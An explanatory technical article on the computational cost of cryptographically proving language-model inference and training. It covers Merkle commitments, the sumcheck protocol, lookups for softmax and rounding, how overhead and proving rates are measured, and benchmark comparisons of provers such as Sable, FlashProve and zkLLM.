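# The cost of cryptographically proving AI inference and training, and whether frontier-scale models can be proved

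## What does it mean to prove that a model was run or trained?

A cryptographic proof of a computation is data that convinces someone who did not run a program that the program produced a given output from given inputs. The prover runs the program and makes the proof, and the verifier checks the proof with much less work than running the program again would take. When the program is a neural network, a proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output, and a proof of training shows that a particular procedure, applied to particular data, produced a particular model. One of the main mathematical tools, the sumcheck protocol, dates from 1992. The difficulty is that making a proof takes far more computation than running the program itself.

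### A client and a hosted model

A client who sends a prompt to a company that hosts a language model cannot tell from the reply which model wrote it, whether the server used less precise weights than advertised, or whether it cut the answer short (Solberg, 2026, on *Sable*, a prover for models with public weights). The provider can also skip layers, truncate the prompt or return a cached answer to someone else's similar question, all of which save the provider money (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The reply can be wrong even when the provider is honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that quietly substitute a cheaper model, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

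To give the client evidence, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. A commitment is a short value that fixes a large set of numbers without revealing them. It is usually the root of a Merkle tree. A hash function turns each block of weights into a short fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing one weight changes the root, and nobody knows how to find two sets of weights with the same root. The provider can later reveal any one block and use the few fingerprints along its path to the root to show that it was part of the committed weights.

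Anyone can recompute the commitment for a model with public weights. For a closed model, the commitment identifies which model is meant but doesn't show how good or safe it is. This is still useful to outside evaluators. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that an evaluator currently has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. With a commitment, the evaluation and every later reply can refer to the same root.

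The provider then sends each reply y with a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed used to choose the words, and F is the exact rule the model uses to turn these into text. The server must not pick the seed.

A false claim can still pass verification, with a probability called the soundness error. This error has to be very small because a cheating provider can retry in private until an attempt passes. Sable's soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹, so a server that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴³.

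Closed providers also need zero knowledge, which means that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Proofs without this property leak information. Each Sable proof, for example, opens a small random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, but it doesn't hide the client's prompt from the provider, who reads it unencrypted as with any hosted model. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system that proves a model layer by layer, acknowledges this limit.

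How much a proof establishes depends on its exact claim. Song's claim is that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, checks one token (a word or piece of a word) per proof by default, according to Solberg. Sable's claim covers every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop. Without a stopping rule, the first half of a valid answer would also count as valid, so a server could save money by cutting answers short.

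Other kinds of evidence take less computation than a cryptographic proof. Some chips can attest to the code they ran, but the client must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Another party can rerun the computation, but it needs the weights, which a closed provider will not share. A signed receipt comes from the provider whose claim is in doubt. Song concludes that none of these suits a single closed provider dealing with the public. A cryptographic proof relies only on mathematical assumptions, and anyone can check it at any time without the weights.

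### What a language model computes

The cost of a proof depends on the computation behind it. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) on which Solberg ran most of the Sable measurements. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 64 in this model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for proofs about trained models, condenses the whole computation into three formulas, which in simplified notation are:

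h₀ = Embed(x), hₖ₊₁ = Blockₖ(hₖ), z = hW

Here x is the sequence of tokens, h is their numerical representation, Blockₖ is the k-th layer, and W is a matrix applied to the last layer's output. The result, z, contains a score for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

Most of the arithmetic inside the layers consists of matrix products, in which each output number is a sum of input numbers, each multiplied by a weight. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so as a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. For Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 4,096 tokens, that comes to 2 × 32 billion × 4,096, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. Llama 4 Maverick, on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, has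 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token, so each token takes about 34 billion operations.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of each layer that combines information across tokens. For each token, the model computes a score s against that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one, the i-th share being exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), and the model uses the shares to form a weighted average. Because of these pairwise comparisons, the work grows with the square of the text's length. Attention is a small part of the work for short texts, but at 16,384 tokens it makes up about half of Sable's work.

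A model reads tokens much faster than it writes them, although the arithmetic per token is nearly the same. It can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, a phase called prefill, so it fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. It has to write the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before, and it must fetch all the weights again for each one. Solberg's serving software read a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds, about 3,300 tokens per second, and then wrote 27.5 tokens per second on the same GPU. Proving avoids the slow phase because the reply already exists when proving starts. The prover can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass and show, at each position, that the next token was the right one.

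Training repeats one step many times. The forward pass predicts the tokens of a batch of text, much as in prefill. The backward pass starts from the prediction errors and works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust every weight, usually along with running averages of earlier gradients. For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to pass the error to the layer below. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and token and the backward pass takes 4, so training takes about 6. The optimizer's update adds a few more per parameter, but only once per step, and a step can cover millions of tokens. The estimate of 6 therefore leaves the update out, although a complete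 proof must include it.

Under the rule, training a model of 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, some seven billion times as many as the 4,096-token request above. A full proof of training would show that the committed procedure, applied to committed data and starting from committed weights, produced the committed final weights. The term "proof of training" is sometimes used for weaker claims. *zkLLMPoT* has the term in its title, but it certifies the result of an evaluation that an auditor chooses, run on a committed checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). This proves something about what the training produced, which is a much smaller claim than proving every step.

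### From the computation to a proof

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers in a finite field, using arithmetic modulo a prime p, so results that reach p wrap round to zero, like the hours on a clock. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order in which the GPU adds them, so the same prompt can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Most provers therefore replace the network with an integer model, a fixed-precision version with exactly defined rounding. This reduces accuracy. On a standard test text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The designers must also keep the intermediate values small enough not to wrap, because the proof system would otherwise accept a result that is wrong by exactly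 p.

The prover runs the integer model and records the trace, which consists of all the intermediate values that the proof has to account for. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the trace contains about 600 billion numbers, more than the memory of the GPU or its host machine can hold at once. The prover then commits to the trace, as it did to the weights, and cannot change it afterward without being detected.

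If the verifier now opened and checked only a few entries, it would almost surely miss a single wrong number among 600 billion. Polynomials solve this, as Daftardar, Sweezy and Reagen explain on the blog Computer Architecture Today. The prover treats each long list of numbers as the values of a polynomial, so the rules the trace must obey become equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a check at one random point exposes even a single wrong entry with near certainty, provided the prover committed before learning the point. In practice, no verifier needs to be online to pick the point. The prover derives each point by hashing all the messages so far, which makes it as hard to manipulate as a random draw.

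**Sumcheck** is an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one evaluation. One entry of a matrix product is such a sum. Let the two lists be (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 5), and let the prover claim that 1·2 + 2·1 + 3·3 + 4·5 = 33. (The example uses ordinary integers; a real protocol works modulo p.)

For each list, the prover draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second half. The first list becomes 1 + 2X and 2 + 2X, and the second becomes 2 + X and 1 + 4X. These expressions give the first half of each list at X = 0 and the second half at X = 1.

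- Round 1: the prover sends g(X) = (1 + 2X)(2 + X) + (2 + 2X)(1 + 4X) = 4 + 15X + 10X². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 29 = 33, draws X = 2 at random and computes g(2) = 74. The lists have shrunk to (5, 6) and (4, 9), and the claim is now that 5·4 + 6·9 = 74.
- Round 2: the prover sends h(Y) = (5 + Y)(4 + 5Y) = 20 + 29Y + 5Y². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 20 + 54 = 74, draws Y = 3 and computes h(3) = 152.
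- End: each list has shrunk to one number, 8 and 19. The prover opens these two values from the commitments, and the verifier checks that 8 · 19 = 152.

A prover who claimed 34 would have to send a different polynomial in the first round, such as 4 + 16X + 10X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 34. At X = 2 this polynomial gives 76 instead of the correct 74, so the prover has another false claim to defend. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance that a false claim escapes detection in each round is at most 2 divided by the size of the field. Over n rounds with polynomials of degree d, the chance is at most nd divided by the size of the field. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Sable draws these challenges from an enlarged field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the chance for such a sum is below 2⁻¹¹⁸.

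Softmax does not reduce to additions and multiplications so easily, because of the exponential. Here provers use a **lookup**, a proof step showing that a value appears in a precomputed table. The table lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair in the trace is one of its rows. A common method works with fractions. To show that the values 4, 7 and 4 all come from a table, the prover states how often each row occurs and shows that

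1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 4) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 7)

at a random Z, with the trace on the left and the table on the right. A value from outside the table would leave a fraction on the left with no counterpart. The 16,384-token sequence needs about 700 billion lookups, and these, together with the commitments, weigh far more in the prover's time than the matrix products do.

### The five costs of a proof

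Pogorelec's report on FlashProve has a figure for each of the costs that a proof brings with it.

| Cost | When it falls due | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Prover time | Every request | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Prover memory | While proving | One 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory |
| One-time commitment | Once per model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
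| Proof size | Every proof sent | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Verifier time | Every proof checked | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |

Designs give up some of these to improve others. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, which Solberg considers impractical to return with every response, though an auditor could accept that size.

Prover time is usually the obstacle because the other requirements are bounded or easy to spread across requests. Thirty-nine minutes over 16 million requests is about 0.15 milliseconds each. The memory fits in a single server. A client can check proofs on an ordinary processor, and only for the replies that matter. But proving takes time for every token, on the same kind of scarce GPU that serves customers. Computer Architecture Today estimates that generating a general-purpose zkSNARK, a compact type of proof, takes five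 to six orders of magnitude longer than running the program itself. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve has reduced the factor to between 72 and 94 per GPU. At that rate, a provider who wanted to prove every reply would still need dozens of proving GPUs for each one that serves customers.

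## How is the cost of proving measured?

The usual measure is overhead, which is the prover's time divided by the plain computation's time on comparable hardware. Published overheads vary widely. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical figure at 1,000 or more, while Solberg reports 17 for one model. Provers have become much faster, but part of the difference arises because people divide by different baselines and count different things as one proof.

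### One proof, several overheads

Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens, of which the last 16 are the model's reply and the rest are the prompt. Solberg also timed the computation without a proof, both with Sable's own integer model and with SGLang, a widely used serving program. The overhead, which is the proving time divided by the time without a proof, ranges from 50 to 200 depending on which of these timings is used.

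| Plain computation | Time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Integer model, prompt and reply | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang with 8-bit floating point (FP8), prompt and reply | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| SGLang with 16-bit floating point (BF16), prompt only | 0.72 s | about 130 |
| SGLang with FP8, prompt only | 0.46 s | about 200 |

Dividing by the integer model's time shows what the proof itself adds, because the proof covers exactly the function that the plain run computes. A provider who would otherwise run FP8 also gives up faster software, so 90 is the better figure for that provider. The figure of 200 excludes the time to generate the reply, although the proof covers the reply too.

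A slow baseline lowers a prover's measured overhead. The overhead of 17 is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that Sable's integer engine runs inefficiently. The engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token, about five times as long as for a dense model of similar total size. The same proof has an overhead of 41 when measured against the time to process the prompt alone.

These comparisons all involve a very short reply. With a longer one, the overhead for the same model, server and proof depends heavily on how many requests the server handles at once. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, the proof would take about 104 seconds at Sable's rate per token. SGLang with FP8 needs about 21 seconds to run the request alone without a proof, so the overhead is about 5. When it handles 32 such requests together, it fetches the weights once for all of them at each step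 and uses about 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request, which raises the overhead to about 74.

According to Song, the baseline for FlashProve is the prefill time of eight H100 GPUs running the model in FP8 on vLLM, another serving program. FlashProve's overhead of roughly 70 to 95 should therefore be compared with Sable's 200. Comparing it with Sable's 50 would wrongly make Sable's overhead look lower. FlashProve's overhead is also measured in GPU time, so if one GPU proves what eight GPUs computed together, an overhead of 80 means that the proof takes 640 times as long as the original computation.

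### The proving rate

Another way to compare provers is to leave the baseline out. The proving rate is the proving time per parameter and token:

proving rate = proving time / (parameters × tokens)

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported a proving time of 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. This gives 803 s / (13 × 10⁹ × 2,048) = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ s, or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Solberg calculated the same rate for three systems:

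| System and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 ps |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 ps |

Dividing a proving rate by the rate at which the hardware runs the model without a proof gives the overhead. SGLang's prefill takes 0.46 seconds, or about 0.0035 picoseconds per parameter per token, so a proving rate of 0.69 picoseconds per parameter per token is again an overhead of about 200 times.

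The rate is an incomplete measure because proving time doesn't grow in exact proportion to the parameters and the tokens. On the same GPU and with the same number of tokens, zkLLM took 73.9 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 713 seconds for one with 13 billion. The larger model had 104 times as many parameters but took less than 10 times as long, so the rate fell from 289 to 27 picoseconds. Sun, Li and Zhang attribute this partly to the GPU, which works more efficiently on larger blocks of numbers. Rates are therefore easier to compare between models of similar size.

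Very short texts distort the rate even more. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proved TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 8 tokens in 94.8 seconds and on 16 tokens in 99.0 seconds. The rate drops from about 10,800 to 5,600 picoseconds with the same prover, because most of the time goes into handling the weights, and that time doesn't depend on the number of tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) similarly reports that, for two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by a factor of only about 1.8. Rates measured on a few dozen tokens are therefore almost no help in estimating the rate for texts of several thousand.

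Attention makes the rate higher for long texts. Sable's rate is 0.48 picoseconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each and 0.75 picoseconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total.

For a mixture of experts, the table uses only the parameters active for a token. Dividing FlashProve's time by all 400.7 billion parameters of Llama 4 Maverick would give 0.023 picoseconds instead of 0.56, making the system seem about 25 times faster.

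### The price of one token

Two papers have made proofs look thousands of times slower than they are by wrongly multiplying zkLLM's times by the number of tokens in a reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), which proposes a check that takes less computation for verifiers who hold the weights, states that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it. It multiplies both times by 2,000 and concludes that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), which proposes a similar check, correctly describes the 986 seconds as commitment time and the 803 seconds as proving time per forward pass, but it repeats the multiplication and gives the 18 days as proving time.

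In *zkLLM*, the prover takes 986 seconds to commit to the model, which it does only once. It then takes 803 seconds to prove a pass over a whole text of 2,048 tokens, and the verifier needs 3.95 seconds. A 2,000-token reply to a short prompt fits into one such text, so proving it would take about 13 minutes.

The prover handles the finished text in a single pass, so each new token doesn't need its own proof and the multiplication doesn't make sense. A single pass is enough because the calculation at each position uses only the tokens up to that position, so later text doesn't change it. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of France" and the reply is "is Paris", one pass over all six words gives both the scores after "France", which were used to choose "is", and the scores after "is", which were used to choose "Paris".

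Both proposals that repeat the estimate rely on this fact for their own checks. Ong and colleagues have the validator run the finished text through the model once, and Karvonen and colleagues explain how one pass yields the scores at every position. The zkLLM measurements used sample texts from a standard dataset, so a proof of a real reply would also have to cover the choice of each token. This adds little proving time, since Solberg found that Sable's proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote.

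Multiplying a measured proving time to estimate the time for more tokens is misleading even when the measurement really covers only a few tokens. Lim and Yong measured 99 seconds for 16 tokens, whereas doubling their time for 8 tokens would predict 190.

A prover may process many more tokens than it checks. FlashProve's 110 tokens per second come from batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. The proofs cover the computation on all of these tokens, but by default the system checks the choice of only one token per proof, which amounts to 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than whether the token had the highest score. Sable applies the exact highest-score test to every token of the reply, so the similar rates in the table come with different guarantees.

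### What else has to match

The guarantees differ in other ways too. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights and Sable doesn't, which makes Sable's task easier. But Sable fixes every rounding step, while zkLLM accepts small deviations, which Sun, Li and Zhang chose to keep the total error in the output at about 0.01. Nobody knows how many seconds either difference adds or saves, so the rates can't simply be corrected for them.

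Provers also differ in the accuracy of the models they prove, and a fast prover can produce correct proofs for a model too inaccurate to be useful. In early experiments, Lim and Yong converted TinyLlama to integers with only 12 bits for the values passed from layer to layer, and the model wrote nonsense. With about 24 bits it worked again. A proof would have been equally valid for either version. More precision can also take more proving time. Solberg estimates that widening two of the inputs to attention in Sable from 8 to 12 bits would recover about a third of the accuracy lost on a standard test text, but would multiply the proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.7 for 16,384.

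Stricter security also requires more proving. The system Song describes proves random samples of the computation, and the number of samples depends on how much wrong computation the verifier will tolerate. With a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, it takes 315 samples to catch a provider who gets at least half of the work wrong. Catching one who gets at least a tenth wrong takes 2,073 samples, or about 6.6 times as much proving. If the randomness comes from outside and an error of 2⁻²⁰ is enough, 153 samples suffice for the threshold of one half. A proving time for this system is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the soundness error and the source of randomness.

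Reported rates also depend on the hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the one used for zkLLM, and they run at a higher clock speed, so some of the 44-fold difference between their rates comes from hardware rather than better proof methods. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. The larger number shows how soon a client could have the proof, but estimating the cost requires dividing it by the number of machines.

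Some of the work is done only once per model or machine, and some reported proving times include it. In its comparison of several systems, *zkLLMPoT* lists the time to commit to the weights separately for some and includes it in the proving time for others. Its own prover takes 138 seconds to commit to a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 53 seconds to make a proof, so including the commitment would make a single proof appear to take 3.6 times as long. The commitment time hardly matters for a provider who makes millions of proofs with the same weights, but an auditor who checks many models once each needs a new commitment every time. Sable compiles its GPU programs when it first runs on a new machine, so the first proof there takes 1,530 seconds instead of 92.

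Finally, a proving time may come from a complete run or from adding up measurements of the parts. The times in *NanoZK* mostly come from separate tests of the two main parts of a layer, attention and the feed-forward network, on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* ran complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, and its figure for a layer of GPT-2's size, 768 numbers wide, is a projection to a GPU. The feed-forward test took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, because the proof system reserved the same amount of space each time and left most of it empty for the smaller networks. The number of weights in the feed-forward network grows with the square of the width, so the proving time per weight falls by a factor of 144 between the smallest and largest widths without any improvement in the prover.

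Adding up the costs of a proof's parts tends to give too low a total, because it misses whatever happens between the parts. Before building Sable, Solberg counted the numbers, lookups and constraints that a proof would need and multiplied them by estimated unit costs. This predicted 37.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens. The finished prover takes 2.45 times as long, partly because each layer involves thousands of small steps that leave most of the GPU idle. The estimated count of numbers to commit was within about 5 percent of the actual count, so the error was in the timing. To distinguish estimates from measurements, Song labels every technical claim as measured, estimated, proved, assumed or still open.

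Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a complete proof. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering only particular components, such as softmax, while Sun, Li and Zhang say that it covers the entire inference process. This matters for any claim of a speedup, because proofs of the components prove the model's reply only if the prover also shows that each component's output is the next one's input. Missing information can also prevent a comparison. zkGPT, a prover for GPT-2, takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, but Solberg could not calculate a rate because its developers didn't state the number of tokens.

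### Benchmarks with a common task

The most direct way around these problems is to give several provers the same task on the same terms. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), from the company Modulus Labs, does this for neural networks. It tests six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix products with a fixed function applied to each number. The systems are Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN, of which only zkCNN was designed for neural networks. The paper measures how proving time and memory grow with the networks' size and depth, looks for each system's bottleneck, and compares the results with what commercial uses would need. It concludes by arguing for a custom prover. Because perceptrons have no attention or softmax, a ranking from this test may not hold for language models.

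Two provers can run what looks like the same task and prove different things. *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) addresses this problem by attaching to every task a contract that specifies the public claim the proof has to establish. Each prover runs in an isolated container, and a separate host program accepts the timing only after checking that the public values match the contract and that the proof passed verification. For a language model, the contract would have to name the weights, the integer version, the length of the text and the tokens whose choice the proof checks.

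Hulek and colleagues tested eight proof systems on six main tasks, and none was best at everything. With eight processor cores, Plonky3 and Winterfell had the shortest proving times and needed the least memory. Groth16 and ICICLE produced proofs of less than a kilobyte. The zkVMs, which are general-purpose provers for ordinary programs, were easier to program but needed more memory and made larger proofs. A zkVM proof could be shrunk to the size of a Groth16 proof, but this added a lot of proving time. GPUs helped most on large tasks, where their fixed setup overhead was a smaller share of the total, so a small test can understate their benefit. Hulek and colleagues recommend publishing the security settings and memory limits along with every proving time.

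## Where does the prover's time go?

Matrix products take up little of the prover's time, because proving one takes far less work than computing it. The prover spends more time on the values between the products, because it has to commit to them and show that every rounding step and every nonlinear function, such as softmax, gave the right result.

### Matrix products

Let A and B be n × n matrices with the product D. Computing D in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of its n² entries is a sum of n products. A separate sumcheck for each entry would at least double this work. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, instead checks a random mixture of all the entries at once. The verifier draws a random point (r, s), and the prover shows that

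D̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) · B̃(k, s)

where k runs from 1 to n. Ã(r, k) is a weighted sum of the numbers in column k of A, with weights that depend on r. B̃(k, s) is a weighted sum of the numbers in row k of B, with weights that depend on s. D̃(r, s) applies both sets of weights to D.

For 2 × 2 matrices, r and s are single numbers. The two rows get the weights 1 − r and r, and the two columns get 1 − s and s. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so D has the rows (2, 7) and (6, 15). Suppose the verifier draws r = 2 and s = 3.

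- The row weights are −1 and 2, so the rows of A mix to (5, 6).
- The column weights are −2 and 3, so the columns of B, (2, 0) and (1, 3), mix to (−1, 9).
- The right side of the formula is 5 · (−1) + 6 · 9 = 49.
- Mixing the rows and columns of D also gives 49. If the prover had claimed 14 instead of 15 for the last entry, the result would be 43.

This leaves a single sum of n products, which the prover handles with an ordinary sumcheck. Mixing the rows of A takes about n² multiplications, mixing the columns of B takes about the same, and the sumcheck takes only a few times n. The prover therefore adds about 2n² multiplications to the n³ needed to compute the product.

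Thaler measured how much time a proof adds to matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. Multiplying two matrices of size 2,048 took 18.23 seconds, and the proof added 0.13 seconds, or 0.7 percent. At size 1,024, the multiplication took 2.17 seconds and the proof added 0.03. Doubling the size therefore made the multiplication take about eight times as long and the proof only about four times as long.

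An older check by Freivalds adds no work for the prover. The verifier multiplies both sides of AB = D by a random vector and compares the results, but it needs every matrix in full, which in a neural network would include the output of every layer. Thaler's method reduces a claim about a mixture of the product's entries to claims about mixtures of each factor's entries, so the prover can work backward from layer to layer without sending the matrices in between.

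In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest matrices inside a layer have 5,120 × 27,648 entries. Multiplying one of them by the numbers for 4,096 tokens takes 580 billion multiplications, while the mixing takes 163 million, about 3,600 times fewer. Mixing the weights accounts for 142 million of those, regardless of the number of tokens. For a single token, the product itself takes only 142 million multiplications, so the proof saves nothing. This is one reason proving rates measured on a few tokens are so poor.

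The multiplications in a proof are slower than those in the model. GPUs have special units for matrix products of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while provers run almost entirely on the ordinary integer units (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Proving a large matrix product still takes little time. Solberg measured 371 billion multiplications per second in Sable's enlarged field. At that rate, the proof's 163 million multiplications take less than half a millisecond, not counting the time to fetch the numbers from memory. The product itself would take about 1.2 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100.

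### Rounding and lookups

Multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers produces much larger numbers, up to 29 bits in Sable, but the next multiplication needs 8-bit inputs again. The integer model therefore has to round after every matrix multiplication. Rounding can't be written as a few additions and multiplications, so the prover commits to the rounded value and separately proves that it is correct.

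For example, to divide x by 16 and round to the nearest whole number c, the prover shows that x + 8 − 16c lies between 0 and 15. If x is 1,003, the correct c is 63, which gives 1,003 + 8 − 1,008 = 3. A false claim of 62 would give 19, which is out of range. Sable checks the range with a lookup. A second lookup limits the size of c, because a c that is far too large or small could otherwise make x + 8 − 16c wrap round modulo p and land in the range. A rounded output usually requires one committed number and two lookups. Each input to attention requires three committed numbers, because the model also cuts off values that don't fit into 8 bits.

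Sable encodes the committed numbers with an error-correcting code, which doubles their count, and hashes the result into a Merkle tree. Later the prover has to open the commitment, which means proving that the sumchecks' final values agree with it.

A lookup also takes much more work than reading a table. Each lookup contributes one fraction to the sum described earlier. The prover adds these fractions in a tree, first in pairs, then pairs of the results, until one fraction is left. Each addition takes three multiplications in the enlarged field, and each level of the tree needs its own sumcheck.

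Normalization, which rescales the numbers for each token to a standard size, needs one lookup per token for an inverse square root and a rounding step for every number. The activation function in the feed-forward network needs a lookup for every number it processes. Softmax needs at least one lookup for every attention score.

*zkLLMPoT* gives the proving time for each type of operation in four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on texts of 512 tokens:

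| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| All products with weight matrices | 4.1–6.0 s |
| Normalization | 2.6–3.1 s |
| Activation function | 3.0–5.0 s |
| Products that give the attention scores | 4.6–10.3 s |
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
| Total | 41–59 s |

One of these models, OPT-1.3B, has 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Each layer therefore has 32 × 512², or 8.4 million, scores. A single table of the exponential function would be too large, so the prover splits each input into digits and uses a small table for each digit. This works because, for example, exp(−(1,000a + b)) = exp(−1,000a) · exp(−b). For each score, the prover then has to look up every digit and prove the multiplication that combines the results.

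Softmax can take a smaller share of the time than this. Sable needs only one lookup per score because it uses a single table with 8.4 million inputs, and it skips nearly all pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. In a profile of a slightly earlier version, softmax took 0.12 of the 0.90 seconds per layer in the main proving phase, even with 4,096 tokens, and 1.25 of 4.22 seconds with 16,384 tokens. The times in *zkLLMPoT* are also sums of times from separate tests on artificial data, so they leave out any work between the operations.

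### The price of a committed number

Solberg's early estimate for Sable is based on the H100 time that three operations take. Committing to a number takes 0.39 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or about 0.23 with the code that Sable uses. A lookup takes 0.15 nanoseconds. Each term in a constraint, one of the equations that the trace has to satisfy, takes 0.055 nanoseconds. The estimate assumes less time for the first rounds of sumchecks, where the numbers are still small, and adds the time to run the AI model and open the weights.

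Committing to the trace takes much longer than inference. For a text of 4,096 tokens, inference with Qwen2.5-32B takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 would finish these in 0.27 seconds at its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which real serving software doesn't reach. The trace has 8.3 × 10¹⁰ committed numbers, or one for about every 3,200 operations. Committing to each number takes 0.23 nanoseconds, enough time for about 230,000 operations at peak speed. The whole commitment therefore takes about 19 seconds, roughly 70 times as long as inference at peak speed.

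Committing the numbers for each new proof takes an estimated 70 times as long as ideal inference. This excludes the 3.4 × 10¹⁰ numbers for the weights, which the provider encodes only once. Including them gives Sable's total of 1.17 × 10¹¹ committed numbers, or one for every 2,300 operations, and raises the factor to about 100. The 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups add about 16 seconds before discounts, or another 60 times ideal inference.

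Making the proofs of matrix products faster would therefore hardly reduce the overhead. To reduce it, a designer has to commit to fewer numbers, use fewer lookups, or make each commitment or lookup faster. The time per committed number depends on the type of commitment. *zkLLMPoT* takes 124 to 142 seconds to commit to a billion weights on an A100, or about 130 nanoseconds per weight. That is more than 500 times as long as in Solberg's model, though neither figure is a theoretical minimum. *zkLLMPoT*'s commitments are sums of points on an elliptic curve and use numbers of about 255 bits, while Sable encodes and hashes 31-bit numbers.

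Solberg then converted the prices to Sable's own GPU, which comes out about as fast as an H100 for this work, and compared the predictions with the finished prover:

| Text | Committed numbers in the trace, predicted | Actual | Time, predicted | Measured | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4,096 tokens | 7.87 × 10¹⁰ | 8.29 × 10¹⁰ | 37.7 s | 92.5 s | 2.45 |
| 4 × 4,096 tokens | 3.15 × 10¹¹ | 3.21 × 10¹¹ | 146.4 s | 253.1 s | 1.73 |
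| 1 × 16,384 tokens | 5.84 × 10¹¹ | 6.03 × 10¹¹ | 254.2 s | 397.5 s | 1.56 |

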